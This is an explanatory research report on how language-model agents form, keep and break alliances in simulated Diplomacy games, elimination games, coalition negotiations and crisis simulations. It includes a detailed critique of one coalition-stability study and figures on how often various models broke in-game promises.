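# Coalitions and alliances among language model agents in simulated politics

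## What counts as an alliance between language model agents?

A language model agent is a language model run by a program that repeatedly gives it a situation, a role and a memory, and carries out its text output as messages, votes or moves. Researchers put several agents into a board game, an elimination game, simulated coalition talks or a simulated international crisis, and record whom they side with, what they promise and when they break with each other. People have long taken part in such exercises, but language models have only recently joined them. Cicero, Meta's system that reached human-level play in the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, still needed training on records of human games and a separate planning program. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets an ordinary model play the same game from written instructions alone.

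In the transcripts of these games, agents often talk about pacts, trust and loyalty. Whether this talk reflects an actual alliance depends on how the simulation works and how "alliance" is defined.

### One turn, step by step

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power. They negotiate freely, then write orders that all take effect at once. The first player to hold 18 supply centres (the provinces that sustain armies and fleets) wins.

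Duffy and colleagues' software begins each turn by converting the board into text. The model receives its role, such as Germany, and its goal, along with the position of every unit, the owner of every centre, the legal orders for its own units, and the recent orders of all powers with their outcomes. It then receives the agent's own notes, which contain its current aims, a private diary, and a label for each other power on a five-step scale from "Enemy" to "Ally".

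Next the model writes messages, some to a single power and some to everyone. All seven agents write at the same time, and in the benchmark games they do so three times before each set of orders. The model then summarizes the talks, including what it agreed to, whether it intends to keep the agreement, and any change in the labels. The instructions include a warning that the full log will not be available when orders are due, so the summary has to include whatever matters. Last, the model reasons in writing and lists its orders in the game's notation. A game engine works out the result, and the new board becomes the opening text of the next turn.

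The model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent "remembers" a pact only by reading a note about it. If the model answers too slowly or in a broken format, the program tries again, and if that fails, it by default leaves the units where they are. An ally that promised support and didn't give it may therefore have changed its plan or made a formatting error.

Other simulations use the same loop with different steps. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes an elimination game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Each of seven players picks another for a private exchange, gives a speech to all, and casts a secret vote with a written reason. The player with the most votes leaves, and all players, including eliminated ones, update their memories of the game so far. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a model first assesses the situation and forecasts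 the opponent's move. It then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match.

### What the experimenter writes

Everything a model reads, apart from what the agents write, comes from the experimenter or the experimenter's program. The role, the goal, the memory format and the permitted actions can each produce something that looks like an alliance before the agents have worked out anything about one another.

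*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulates the dispute over Greenland with agents playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. The model playing Denmark has learned from decades of writing in which Denmark and Canada are on the same side, so if those two agents back each other, the role names alone might explain it. Adl and Williams raise the same concern, that a model may be reasoning through the game or merely reacting to a label such as "Russia".

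The goals that agents are given can push them towards alliances or away from them. The standard Diplomacy instructions include the advice to expand aggressively, which gives agents a reason to fall out with their neighbours. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, do roughly the opposite in their simulated coalition talks, where party agents are instructed to name their red lines, find shared objectives and propose syntheses. An agreement at the end of such talks may show only that the agents followed instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of studies that simulate societies with language models, includes a "minimal control" rule against this, under which a prompt should supply the setting and the possible actions but leave out the behaviour under study. Under a companion rule, agents should not recognise the experiment. Training text contains the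 classic experiments, so a model that recognises a Prisoner's Dilemma may respond to the theory it has read about instead of the situation it has been given.

The memory format is less conspicuous and perhaps more influential. The Diplomacy software makes the agent file every other power under one of five headings, including "Ally", and shows it that label again on the next turn. An alliance may last partly because the agent keeps rereading the label. Under Payne's rule, old events fade from the agent's memory, but cases in which the opponent went far beyond its stated intentions stay vivid whatever their age, so a long grudge is partly a result of the experimenter's design. Researchers can also change how far back the memory reaches. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies it from no past rounds to 80. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026),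 agents with memories of different lengths move about a plane and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with whoever is near. A cluster of cooperating neighbours there would look very much like an alliance.

Murphy's rules require each player to choose a partner for a private talk in every elimination round, so pairs form even if no player wants one. Adl and Williams offer eight actions, and none of them is to wait. If an undecided Canada chooses "institutional appeal" because it is the mildest option, it is recorded as having turned to NATO, the UN or the Arctic Council. Even the names of the options may matter. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test that replaces the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" to find out how much of the cooperation depends on the words. The wording and story around a decision, as distinct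 from its payoffs, are usually called its framing.

### Coalition, alliance and bloc

Suppose agents A to E must vote to remove either F or G from a game. They have exchanged no messages, and all five vote to remove G.

So far this is only a unanimous vote. If G's speech was poor, each of the five agents might have had an 80% chance of voting against G on its own. If they voted independently, all five would vote against G with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so we would expect six or seven unanimous results in 20 similar votes by chance. If there were 15, something would be linking the agents' votes, and the agents would count as a **bloc**, a group that acts or votes together more often than its members' separate tendencies would produce, whether or not they agreed to. The number expected by chance can be much higher when the five are copies of one model. If each copy votes against G 98%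 of the time, they will be unanimous about 90% of the time even if they vote independently.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) study a similar case in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They mix models from several families, vary whether the agents can see each other's family labels, and give no reward for splitting into groups. They test whether agents with the same label agree more often than chance would predict by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement after many random shuffles of the labels. A group that divides along its labels shows what they call factionalism, a bloc structure that requires no pact between the agents.

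A **coalition** is a set of agents that pool votes, resources or moves for a joint result. If the rules of a game let agents A to E hand their votes to A, who casts all five together, they form a coalition that the program guarantees. An **alliance** is a coalition that rests on stated promises that nothing outside the agents enforces. For example, A writes to the other four proposing that they all vote against G today and that none of the five votes against another tomorrow. The four accept, but the program will still count a vote against A tomorrow like any other vote.

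If B then knowingly breaks the promise by voting against A, that is a **betrayal**. B might also break the promise by mistake, because its summary of the talks left the promise out and it has no record of having made it, but the vote would look the same in the results.

Real transcripts are messier than this. In a game log that Murphy prints, two players agree in the first round not to vote against each other and to vote together against whoever gives the weakest speech, which fits the definition of an alliance well. Later a third player admits to non-vote pacts with several others but insists that they are "not a voting bloc". This is partly right, since a promise not to vote against someone pools very little. The player's pacts also show that such agreements can overlap. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), by contrast, assumes that every agent belongs to exactly one coalition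 at a time. This makes it easier to study whether a division into groups is stable, meaning that no agent would gain by leaving, but in Diplomacy a player can have understandings with three neighbours at once, and they may be incompatible.

### Why an unenforced promise might hold

An agent can make a promise without losing anything, and nothing enforces it. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Suppose two allies each score 3 points if both keep their word and 1 point if both break it, while a lone traitor scores 5 and the victim 0. Each agent then scores more by breaking its promise, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps its word and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. In a single round the promise changes none of these scores, so an agent that cares only about points has no reason to honour it or believe it.

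Agents have more reason to keep a promise if they may meet again. Suppose two agents meet again after each round with probability *p*, and each refuses all further cooperation once the other has cheated. Always keeping the promise brings an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*) points. Breaking it now brings 5 points, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Loyalty is at least as good whenever *p* is 0.5 or more. Liu and colleagues tell their agents the probability of another round, for example 99%, at which loyalty would be worth 300 points here and betrayal 104. The Folk Theorem is the more general result that cooperation can be in each player's own interest if the players value the future enough.

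An alliance in a repeated game can be self-sustaining, but it need not be. Mutual betrayal is also self-sustaining in the same game, since nobody gains by being the only one to trust. For an alliance to sustain itself, the agents must be able to detect a breach and remember it when they next decide, which depends on the experimenter's settings. The game must also have no known last round. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by betraying the other in it. Foreseeing this, neither has much reason to stay loyal in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

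Reputation can partly replace repeated play in discouraging betrayal. A player who has betrayed one ally may find no other, even if the victim has left the game. In *Agent Island*, for example, the eliminated players choose the winner from the last two, so a finalist who got there by breaking promises has to seek votes from the players they betrayed.

### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, including histories of wars and treaties, game theory textbooks and many stories about friends and traitors. From these it gains a sense of how allies talk and when they tend to fall out. In post-training, people or other models rate its answers, and the developers adjust it towards the preferred ones, which tends to make it helpful, agreeable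 and cautious. Many recent models are also post-trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where the reward depends on correct results and hardly at all on politeness. Van Mulders and colleagues argue that training on human ratings makes a model unsuited to party politics because it leaves the model neutral and accommodating. They therefore train their agents further, first on answers in a party's own voice and then on pairs of answers to the same question, one partisan and the other non-committal or hostile to the party. The second step makes the partisan answer more likely and the other less likely.

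An agent's decision to ally or defect has two rival explanations. The first is **strategic reasoning**, in which the agent chooses based on the results it expects, given the incentives and how the others are likely to act. The second is a **training prior**, a tendency from the model's training that the agent shows regardless of the incentives.

An agent that keeps its word for 30 rounds may have done the calculation in the previous section, or it may have learned in training that a good assistant keeps its word. Tracing the behaviour to training doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the ability to reason also comes from training. Changing the payoffs while keeping the wording the same, and checking whether the behaviour changes, can distinguish them. Tests of this kind come later in the report.

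### Four kinds of simulation

Diplomacy allows the closest comparison between what agents say and what they do. The engine records every order in a fixed notation, so researchers can check a promise to support a particular attack against the orders. Games are long enough for alliances to form, break down and re-form. However, the game is complex, so a weak player can break promises through incompetence.

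In games with one winner, such as *Agent Island*, every alliance has to end. These games are useful for studying who betrays an ally first, and whom they betray, but poorly suited to studying whether agents could sustain a partnership that both sides would benefit from keeping. Murphy also points out that the models receive no explicit reward for winning and might behave differently if the stakes were higher.

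In coalition talks, parties negotiate the content of an agreement. In the simulation by Van Mulders and colleagues, agents for three Flemish parties negotiate over 22 policy topics under a formateur, the politician who leads the talks and drafts the text. Researchers can trace which party's demands made it into the final agreement. Because the three parties are the ones that governed together after the 2019 election, the simulation can show who gives way to whom, but not which partners the agents would have chosen.

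Simulated crises between states mostly start with alliances already in place. In Adl and Williams's simulation, NATO exists before the agents make their first move, so the five rounds can test whether they stand by an inherited commitment when the alliance's strongest member is the one applying pressure. Payne's crises have only two players, too few for a coalition against a third. They are useful because Payne records signals and actions separately, which allows a direct count of how often a leader's stated intention matches the next move.

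## Do agents choose coalitions that hold together?

We can ask whether an agent has any reason to stay in a group before we ask whether it keeps its promises to that group. Game theorists study this with a simple model called the **hedonic game**, in which each player ranks the groups it could belong to and the outcome is a division of all the players into separate groups. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) gives the usual definition, in which a player's satisfaction depends only on who else is in its group, not on how the outsiders are grouped. This is a strong simplification for politics, since in Diplomacy, for example, Austria has good reason to care whether Russia and Turkey have allied. But the model lets us define exactly what it means for a coalition to hold together.

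### Three kinds of stability

Suppose agents A and B work well together, and C would like to join them. A and B each get 3 points for pairing with each other, 2 for a group of all three, 1 for being alone and 0 for pairing with C. C gets 3 points for the group of three, 2 for pairing with either A or B, and 1 for being alone.

A division of agents into groups is **Nash-stable** if no agent would gain by going off alone or by moving to another group, whether or not that group's members would let it in. It is **individually stable** if no agent would gain by going off alone or by moving to a group whose members would all let it in. It is **core-stable** if no set of agents would all gain by leaving their groups and forming a new one together.

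| Division | Nash-stable | Individually stable | Core-stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | Yes | Yes | No, A and B would leave as a pair |
| A with B, C alone | No, C would join them | Yes, A and B would refuse C | Yes |
| All three alone | No | No | No |

In most political settings a group can turn a newcomer away, so individual stability is often a more realistic test of a single agent's move than Nash stability. It is also much easier to satisfy. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024) proved in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* that the chance that a game with random preferences has a Nash-stable division tends to zero as the number of players grows. They also found an efficient method that produces an individually stable division with high probability.

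### The experiment by Guo, Wu and Yiu

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu tested language model agents against the stricter standard, Nash stability. They used six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each agent had scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, ranging from 0.55 to 0.81. The agents formed groups to answer questions that required a mix of the three skills.

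Guo, Wu and Yiu base the value of a group, *v*(*S*), on the best score any member has in each skill, then subtract a coordination cost of 0.15 × *n*¹·³, where *n* is the number of members. This is 0.15 for an agent alone, about 0.37 for a pair and about 0.63 for a trio. The members share the value equally, so each agent's payoff is *v*(*S*)/*n*.

In each round, every agent compared its current group with the alternatives, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds, in which case it counted as unstable. There were 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. With the plain prompt, the agent stated which group it preferred. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it could think in writing first. The structured prompt asked it to consider the members' skills, how well they complemented each other, the likely performance of each group and the effort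 needed to coordinate.

| Method | Nash-stable endings | Consistency of preferences | Accuracy of group answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Greedy rule (join the group with the highest value per head) | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Plain prompt | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority of several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
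| Structured prompt | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

"Consistency" here means how often an agent gives the same answer when the question is repeated. Stability under the structured prompt fell as the number of agents rose, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. The 30-round limit may explain part of that fall, since the ten-agent games lasted 28.3 rounds on average.

All three models date from 2024 and were several generations old by the time the study appeared. Guo, Wu and Yiu expect newer models to be more consistent and therefore more stable, but they leave testing this to others. The percentages are weak evidence about current models. Testing newer models also wouldn't fix a problem with what the percentages measure.

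### Should anyone have joined a group?

In the paper's worked example, each agent would get about 0.30 to 0.34 alone, about 0.10 in a pair and about 0.02 in a trio. The pair is better than the trio, but by the paper's own formula, no agent should join either one.

The same is true of the six agents in the experiment. Their lowest score in any skill is 0.55, so every agent is worth at least 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40 alone, however the three skills are weighted in the average. Even a pair with perfect scores in all three skills would be worth only (1 − 0.37)/2, or about 0.32, to each member, and larger groups would be worth less. Every agent in a group would therefore gain by leaving it, and the only stable division, in any of the three senses, is the one in which all six work alone.

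Guo, Wu and Yiu did let an agent start an episode alone, and in the final stability check they asked each agent whether it would rather be by itself. Yet with the structured prompt, the agents ended up in 2.8 groups on average, with about two members each. With an average that low, all six agents can have ended up alone in at most 36% of the episodes, and only if every other episode ended in a single group of six. So at least half of the "stable" endings were divisions that some agent should have wanted to leave.

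This is because the final check relied on the agents' stated preferences. Each agent answered three times about each possible move, and the majority answer counted. If no agent said it wanted to move, the division counted as Nash-stable, even if the formula implied otherwise. The 73.2% is therefore the share of episodes that ended with no agent asking to move. This may also explain why the greedy rule scored only 52.1%. If each agent went wherever its value per head was highest, all six would soon be alone and would stay there. But when asked at the end, the models may have said they would rather team up.

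In one episode that Guo, Wu and Yiu present as a success, a GPT-4 agent that had been on its own joined two others because its strength in mathematics complemented their factual knowledge. It estimated that the skills available would improve from 0.72 to 0.83. If we accept that estimate, however, its payoff fell from 0.57 to about 0.07, because it now shared the trio's coordination cost and split the rest three ways.

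The structured prompt, as printed, instructs agents to consider the overhead of larger groups but doesn't include the cost formula, so it would be unfair to blame this result on poor arithmetic. It also instructs them to look for complementary strengths, which draws attention to what a group can offer. Removing that step lowered stability by 7.8 percentage points, more than removing any other. The theory assumes that agents maximise their own payoff, but these agents may have been trying to build a capable team instead. Judging by the accuracy of the groups' answers, they did quite well at that.

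*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tests whether real models do better alone by comparing pairs of models with their members working separately. It counts a team as worthwhile only if it does at least as well as its stronger member. Across 32 tasks, GPT-5 alone scored 0.932 on average. When it worked with a much weaker "nano" model, GPT-5's Shapley value, a standard measure of a member's fair share of the joint result, was 0.668. For a team of two, these two figures imply that the pair scored about 0.40 more than the weaker model did alone. The pair therefore outscored GPT-5 alone only if the weaker model could score above 0.53 by itself.

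### Why the stability theorem doesn't apply

Guo, Wu and Yiu also prove that a Nash-stable division exists under certain conditions. They allow for imperfect agents by assuming **epsilon-rational** preferences. An agent with error ε picks the better of two groups if its payoffs in them differ by more than ε, but may choose wrongly if they differ by less.

The proof adds up the values of all the groups and assumes that this total rises whenever an agent gains by moving. It also assumes that any two different payoffs an agent could receive are at least δ apart, and that ε is less than half of δ, so that agents don't mistake a worse group for a better one. Each move then raises the total. There are only finitely many ways to divide the agents, so the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only when no agent would gain by moving.

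Guo, Wu and Yiu put δ at 0.082, so ε must be below about 0.04. They measured it at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, and acknowledge that these values are too large, by a factor of roughly four to five. ε is probably even further above its limit, because a δ of 0.082 doesn't fit the published skill scores. If the first GPT-4 agent pairs with the second, the best scores are 0.68, 0.76 and 0.76. If it pairs with the first Claude agent, only the factual score changes, from 0.76 to 0.78. With the three scores weighted equally, the two pairs differ by about 0.003 per head, so ε would have to be below 0.002.

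Because the theorem doesn't cover their agents, Guo, Wu and Yiu rely on a second result, a lower bound on the probability of stability. They estimate that a six-agent episode involves about five close decisions, which an agent makes consistently with probability 0.86, and ten easy ones, with probability 0.98. They put the chance that consistent agents reach a stable outcome at 0.90. The bound is therefore 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 0.35, and the observed stability rate of 73.2% is well above it.

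This is weak support for the theory. Random groups were stable 28.3% of the time, so a prediction of 35% is not hard to meet. The 0.90 also comes from the experiment, whereas the theoretical formula for that factor gives only 0.38, which would lower the bound to about 0.15.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the decisions are independent. Two agents running on the same model, with similar prompts, will often make the same mistake. Without independence, the chance of fifteen consistent decisions could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.86. If the factor of 0.90 still holds, the guarantee drops from 0.35 to 0.09. Shared mistakes might even explain why the observed rate was so high, since errors spoil fewer episodes when they occur together.

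The data are also in some doubt. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports the same 73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8%, but for games with 4, 8 and 16 agents, whereas the paper reports them for games with six. At least one of these descriptions is wrong, unless two different experiments gave the same three results to a tenth of a percentage point. The thesis also gives a different guarantee, which subtracts the error rate once for each agent. With the thesis's error rate of 0.157 for GPT-4, that guarantee falls below zero at seven agents.

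### Consistency without rationality

An agent is consistent if it gives the same answer whenever it faces the same choice. It is rational, as we use the word here, if it gives the answer that serves its goal. Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that stability depends mainly on consistency.

Six agents that always answer "I prefer my current group" are perfectly consistent, and any division of them will count as stable from the first round, even one that leaves every agent worse off than it would be alone. An agent that always prefers the group with the best mathematician would be just as predictable, and might settle almost as quickly. An erratic agent may join a group in one round and leave it in the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu describe an episode in which an agent with a plain prompt did this repeatedly.

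Rationality does not guarantee stability either. In another of the paper's examples, a strong agent gets 0.85 alone and a weak one gets 0.25, while as a pair they would get about 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one then gains by leaving. Both agents calculate perfectly and neither changes its preferences, but no division into coalitions is Nash-stable. If the strong agent could refuse to let the weak one in, as individual stability allows, the two would stay apart.

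So consistency isn't sufficient for stability, and the study's results suggest that other things matter too. Guo, Wu and Yiu fit a line through five of their methods and find that consistency predicts stability almost perfectly. But they also ran the structured prompt at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random. At a temperature of 0.7, its consistency fell to 0.64, the same as the plain prompt's at temperature zero. The structured prompt still produced stable endings in 54.3% of cases, against 41.8% for the plain prompt, so something about it other than consistency made agents settle more often.

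Agents can also have systematic preferences unrelated to payoffs. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) describes 225 trials in which agents with assigned personalities chose partners similar to themselves less often than chance would predict. A pattern like this could make groups predictable without making them good for their members. Aziz and Savani (2016), in *Hedonic games*, likewise treat which coalitions will form and which would be better as separate questions.

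In a fairer test, researchers give agents the payoffs and calculate from them whether a coalition is stable, instead of asking the agents. *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) comes close with stable matching, a type of hedonic game in which the groups are pairs. Seven models received ranked lists of preferences and had to produce stable matchings, repair unstable ones and find pairs who would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. Models with advanced reasoning generally did better on easy and medium problems, but all seven struggled to produce stable matchings on the hard ones. Models also often misjudged whether a given matching was stable. However, the models were not among the parties being matched, so they had no stake in the result.

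### Bargaining with known payoffs

In a newer study, *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), the agents do have a stake and the payoffs are explicit. A model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose one plan from a list, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff. The models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B, date from 2025, so this study doesn't test the leading models of 2026 either.

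GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which three groups had conflicting interests and exactly one plan would have made them all better off. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. In effect, two representatives had formed a coalition at the third's expense. Under unanimity, only two of 24 offers passed, and both benefited every group. Unanimity protected the third group mostly by preventing agreement.

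Ali then used Qwen to find out why agreements failed. In each of 60 games under unanimity, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan first asked for one that would benefit all three. In one game, the fallback was worth 41 points to the proposer and 42 to each of the others, and the second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, so the second representative voted no and everyone got the fallback. Another plan would have given the proposer 57 points and still left the other two better off, but it never came to a vote.

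The proposers made this mistake most of the time. They secured a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of the 60 games, although two of the four plans in each game would have done so. Choosing at random would have put such a plan to the vote about half the time. In a second run of the same 60 games, Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, and proposers secured a plan that benefited everyone in 31 games.

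The voters made no such mistakes. Over both runs they passed all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the representative whose group would have lost voted against each of the other 83. Voters were shown the offer compared directly with their own fallback, so they only had to see which number was larger. The proposer had to work out how two others would vote and give up its favourite plan as a result. Qwen failed at the proposer's task, which is the one that matters in building a coalition.

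It is less clear what the proposers learned from the counts. Two plans benefited everyone, and a proposer that understood the voting should have picked the one that gave its own group more. Of the 31 successful proposers, 14 did this and 17 chose the plan that the other representative had requested. Some of the 17 may have been accommodating their colleague. But Ali points out that a proposer could also succeed by choosing any plan marked with a 3, without thinking about the votes, and this rule would produce a nearly even split.

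## How do language models make and break alliances in Diplomacy?

Ali's bargaining games listed each group's payoff for every plan. Diplomacy doesn't list payoffs, so an agent has to judge from the board whose help it needs and what it will have to give up in return. It then has to rely on another player to submit the right order.

### Why no power gets far alone

The board has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres. Six of the seven powers start with three centres and Russia starts with four, which leaves 12 that nobody owns. A power can keep as many units as it has centres. Early in the game, two neighbours can both grow by dividing the unowned centres between them. Later, a power can gain a centre only by taking it from another power. A power needs 18 centres to win alone, so two allies can't both do it, though the survivors can agree on a draw.

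Diplomacy has no dice or cards. Each turn, a unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the home page of a public series of games between models, each unit has a strength of 1, each valid support adds 1, and the stronger side wins a conflict. In a tie, the defender stays where it is.

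Suppose a French army in Burgundy attacks Munich, where a German army is standing. Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which borders Munich.

| What the others do | Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | Germany keeps Munich |
| Italy supports the attack | 2 | 1 | France takes Munich |
| Italy supports the attack, and a German army in Berlin supports Munich | 2 | 2 | Germany keeps Munich |
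| Italy supports the attack, but Austria attacks Tyrolia | 1 | 1 | Germany keeps Munich |

In the last row, Austria's attack cancels the Italian support even if it fails to take Tyrolia. The support also has no effect if it doesn't match France's order, for example if France sends its army to Belgium instead.

When Italy's support works, Italy has used up a unit's turn and France has gained a centre. Italy will want something in return, which France can only promise. France also has to trust Italy, because all players write their orders secretly and at the same time. If Italy does nothing, France wastes a turn, and if Italy attacks a province France has left empty, France may lose a centre.

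### How Cicero won

Meta's Cicero had a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages to fit them. In an online league in 2022, it scored more than twice the human players' average. Meta also built Diplodocus, which played the version without messages. Players of that version can support each other's attacks but can't make promises. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that they have to infer one another's intentions from moves on the board.

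Many people concluded from Cicero's results that it had mastered negotiation as well as tactics. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 24 games, each with two to four humans and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also ended with far more centres than humans who played the same power, such as an average of 6.9 against 1.1 for Turkey.

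Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion by recording each player's intended orders before the talks. They counted an attempt as successful if the player then gave an order that someone had suggested and that was not in the original plan. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded humans in 10.9%.

Cicero also seems to have broken its word less often than humans did. An automatic detector found a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.2% of human messages to Cicero and 1.5% of messages between humans. These rates are rough, since only about half of the breaches the detector flagged were real. Yet humans suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages and other humans in only 7.1% of theirs.

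In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played each other. Three of the seven copies could send messages, which were either ordinary, restricted to moves, or taken at random from old games. The best type of message brought only 0.2 more centres than random messages, a difference within the margin of error. Playing France brought 2.8 more centres than playing Russia, the power with the median result.

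Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won more through strategy than cooperation. The games with human players support this well. The games between copies of Cicero are weaker evidence, because players that share a planner may coordinate fairly well without talking, and Cicero might gain more from talking to a different kind of player.

### Twenty games as France

Duffy and colleagues (AAAI, March 2026) replaced Cicero's special training and planner with a better description of the board. For each unit, their program lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres that the agent doesn't own, with a route to each. Armies and fleets get separate routes because an army can't cross water by itself. With this help, even a model with 24 billion parameters could finish a game.

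In the main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral Small, in games that ran until 1925 at the latest. France scored one point for each year it survived after 1900 and one for each centre it held at the end. If it won early, it was credited with all 25 years and got a bonus point for each year remaining until 1925. A France that survives to 1925 with 16 centres scores 25 + 16 = 41, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

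| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Gemma typically ended with about four centres, hardly more than the three France starts with. The margins of error of the six best models overlap, so their order is not a reliable ranking. The scores measure only how the models performed against a weak opponent. All of these models date from 2025 or shortly before.

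Duffy and colleagues also scored the agents' labels for one another from −2 ("Enemy") to 2 ("Ally"). An agent could label another power an ally without being labelled one in return. Kimi K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's model gave other powers the same label those powers gave them in 60% to 70% of cases. GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships lower than the other side did, while Llama 4 Maverick rated 40% of its relationships higher.

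As a power gained centres, it increasingly labelled the others as enemies, while their view of it stayed closer to neutral. Claude Opus 4 was the only exception. A leader has some reason to change its view first, since it can win only by taking centres from the others. The others have at least as much reason to turn on the leader but, judging by the labels, they seem to have been slow to do so.

### Does talking help?

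o3 remained on good terms with the other powers even when its forces were large, and Kimi K2 did not. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations were holding o3 back, because it was reluctant to take territory from its allies. They therefore repeated the test without messages. With talk, o3 had scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi K2 (p = 0.79), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without talk, o3's lead was 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

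These results are only weak evidence that talking removed o3's advantage. The lead changed by about 2.5 points, and the two p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 for that change. If talking had no effect, a change at least this large would still occur more than a third of the time. Even if the change is real, o3 may have played worse with talk, or Kimi K2 may have played better. A more direct test of the hypothesis would be to check whether o3 passed up poorly defended centres that belonged to powers it called allies.

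In *SPIN-Bench*, a set of planning and negotiation tests, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in an older model. In a four-agent version of Diplomacy, OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 centres without negotiation and 10 with it. With negotiation, GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17 and GPT-4 Turbo from 7 to 8. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts o1's planning.

If so, the disruption didn't affect o1's ability to write working orders. With negotiation, its success rate rose from 70% to 85% for moves and from 44% to 83% for attacks. It may have chosen worse targets or attacked less often, or its opponents may have used the talks to work against it. Diplomacy results also vary a lot from game to game, so we can't learn much about the cause by comparing single totals.

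### Which promises did the models break?

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types, and another compared each promise with France's next orders. We discuss how far such a judge can be trusted in a later section. The average share of promises broken per game ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. We can't compare these figures with the figure of about 1% for Cicero and its human opponents, because that is a share of all messages, and most of those messages contained no promise.

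| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 65.8% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 78.1% |
| Defence | 18.9% | 49.3% | 34.1% | 28.7% |
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 29.9% | 25.3% | 23.2% |

Defence here mostly means non-aggression pacts, and neutrality means staying out of someone else's conflict. The models also differed in what they promised. Joint attacks made up 47.9% of Kimi K2's promises and 25.2% of Gemini's, and every model often broke promises of that type. This explains some, but not most, of the difference in how often the two models broke their promises. If Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini but broken each type as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

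The rest of the gap comes mainly from agreements on defence and neutrality. Kimi K2 broke both types more than twice as often as Gemini, while the two models had similar rates for joint attacks and support. An agent usually has to act, for example by attacking, to break a non-aggression pact, so a formatting error is a less likely explanation. Eight games per model is a small sample, but this difference is the best evidence in the study that some models are more reliable allies than others.

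Kimi K2 gained no clear advantage from breaking promises. In the main test, it scored 1.1 points more than Gemini, well within the margin of error. Mistral Small broke an estimated 46% of its promises and scored much worse than either.

### Choice or mistake?

All four models broke promises of support and joint attack most often, and promises of neutrality least often. Duffy and colleagues suggest that this is strategic, with the models making promises they can easily keep, such as neutrality, and breaking those that would limit their freedom most.

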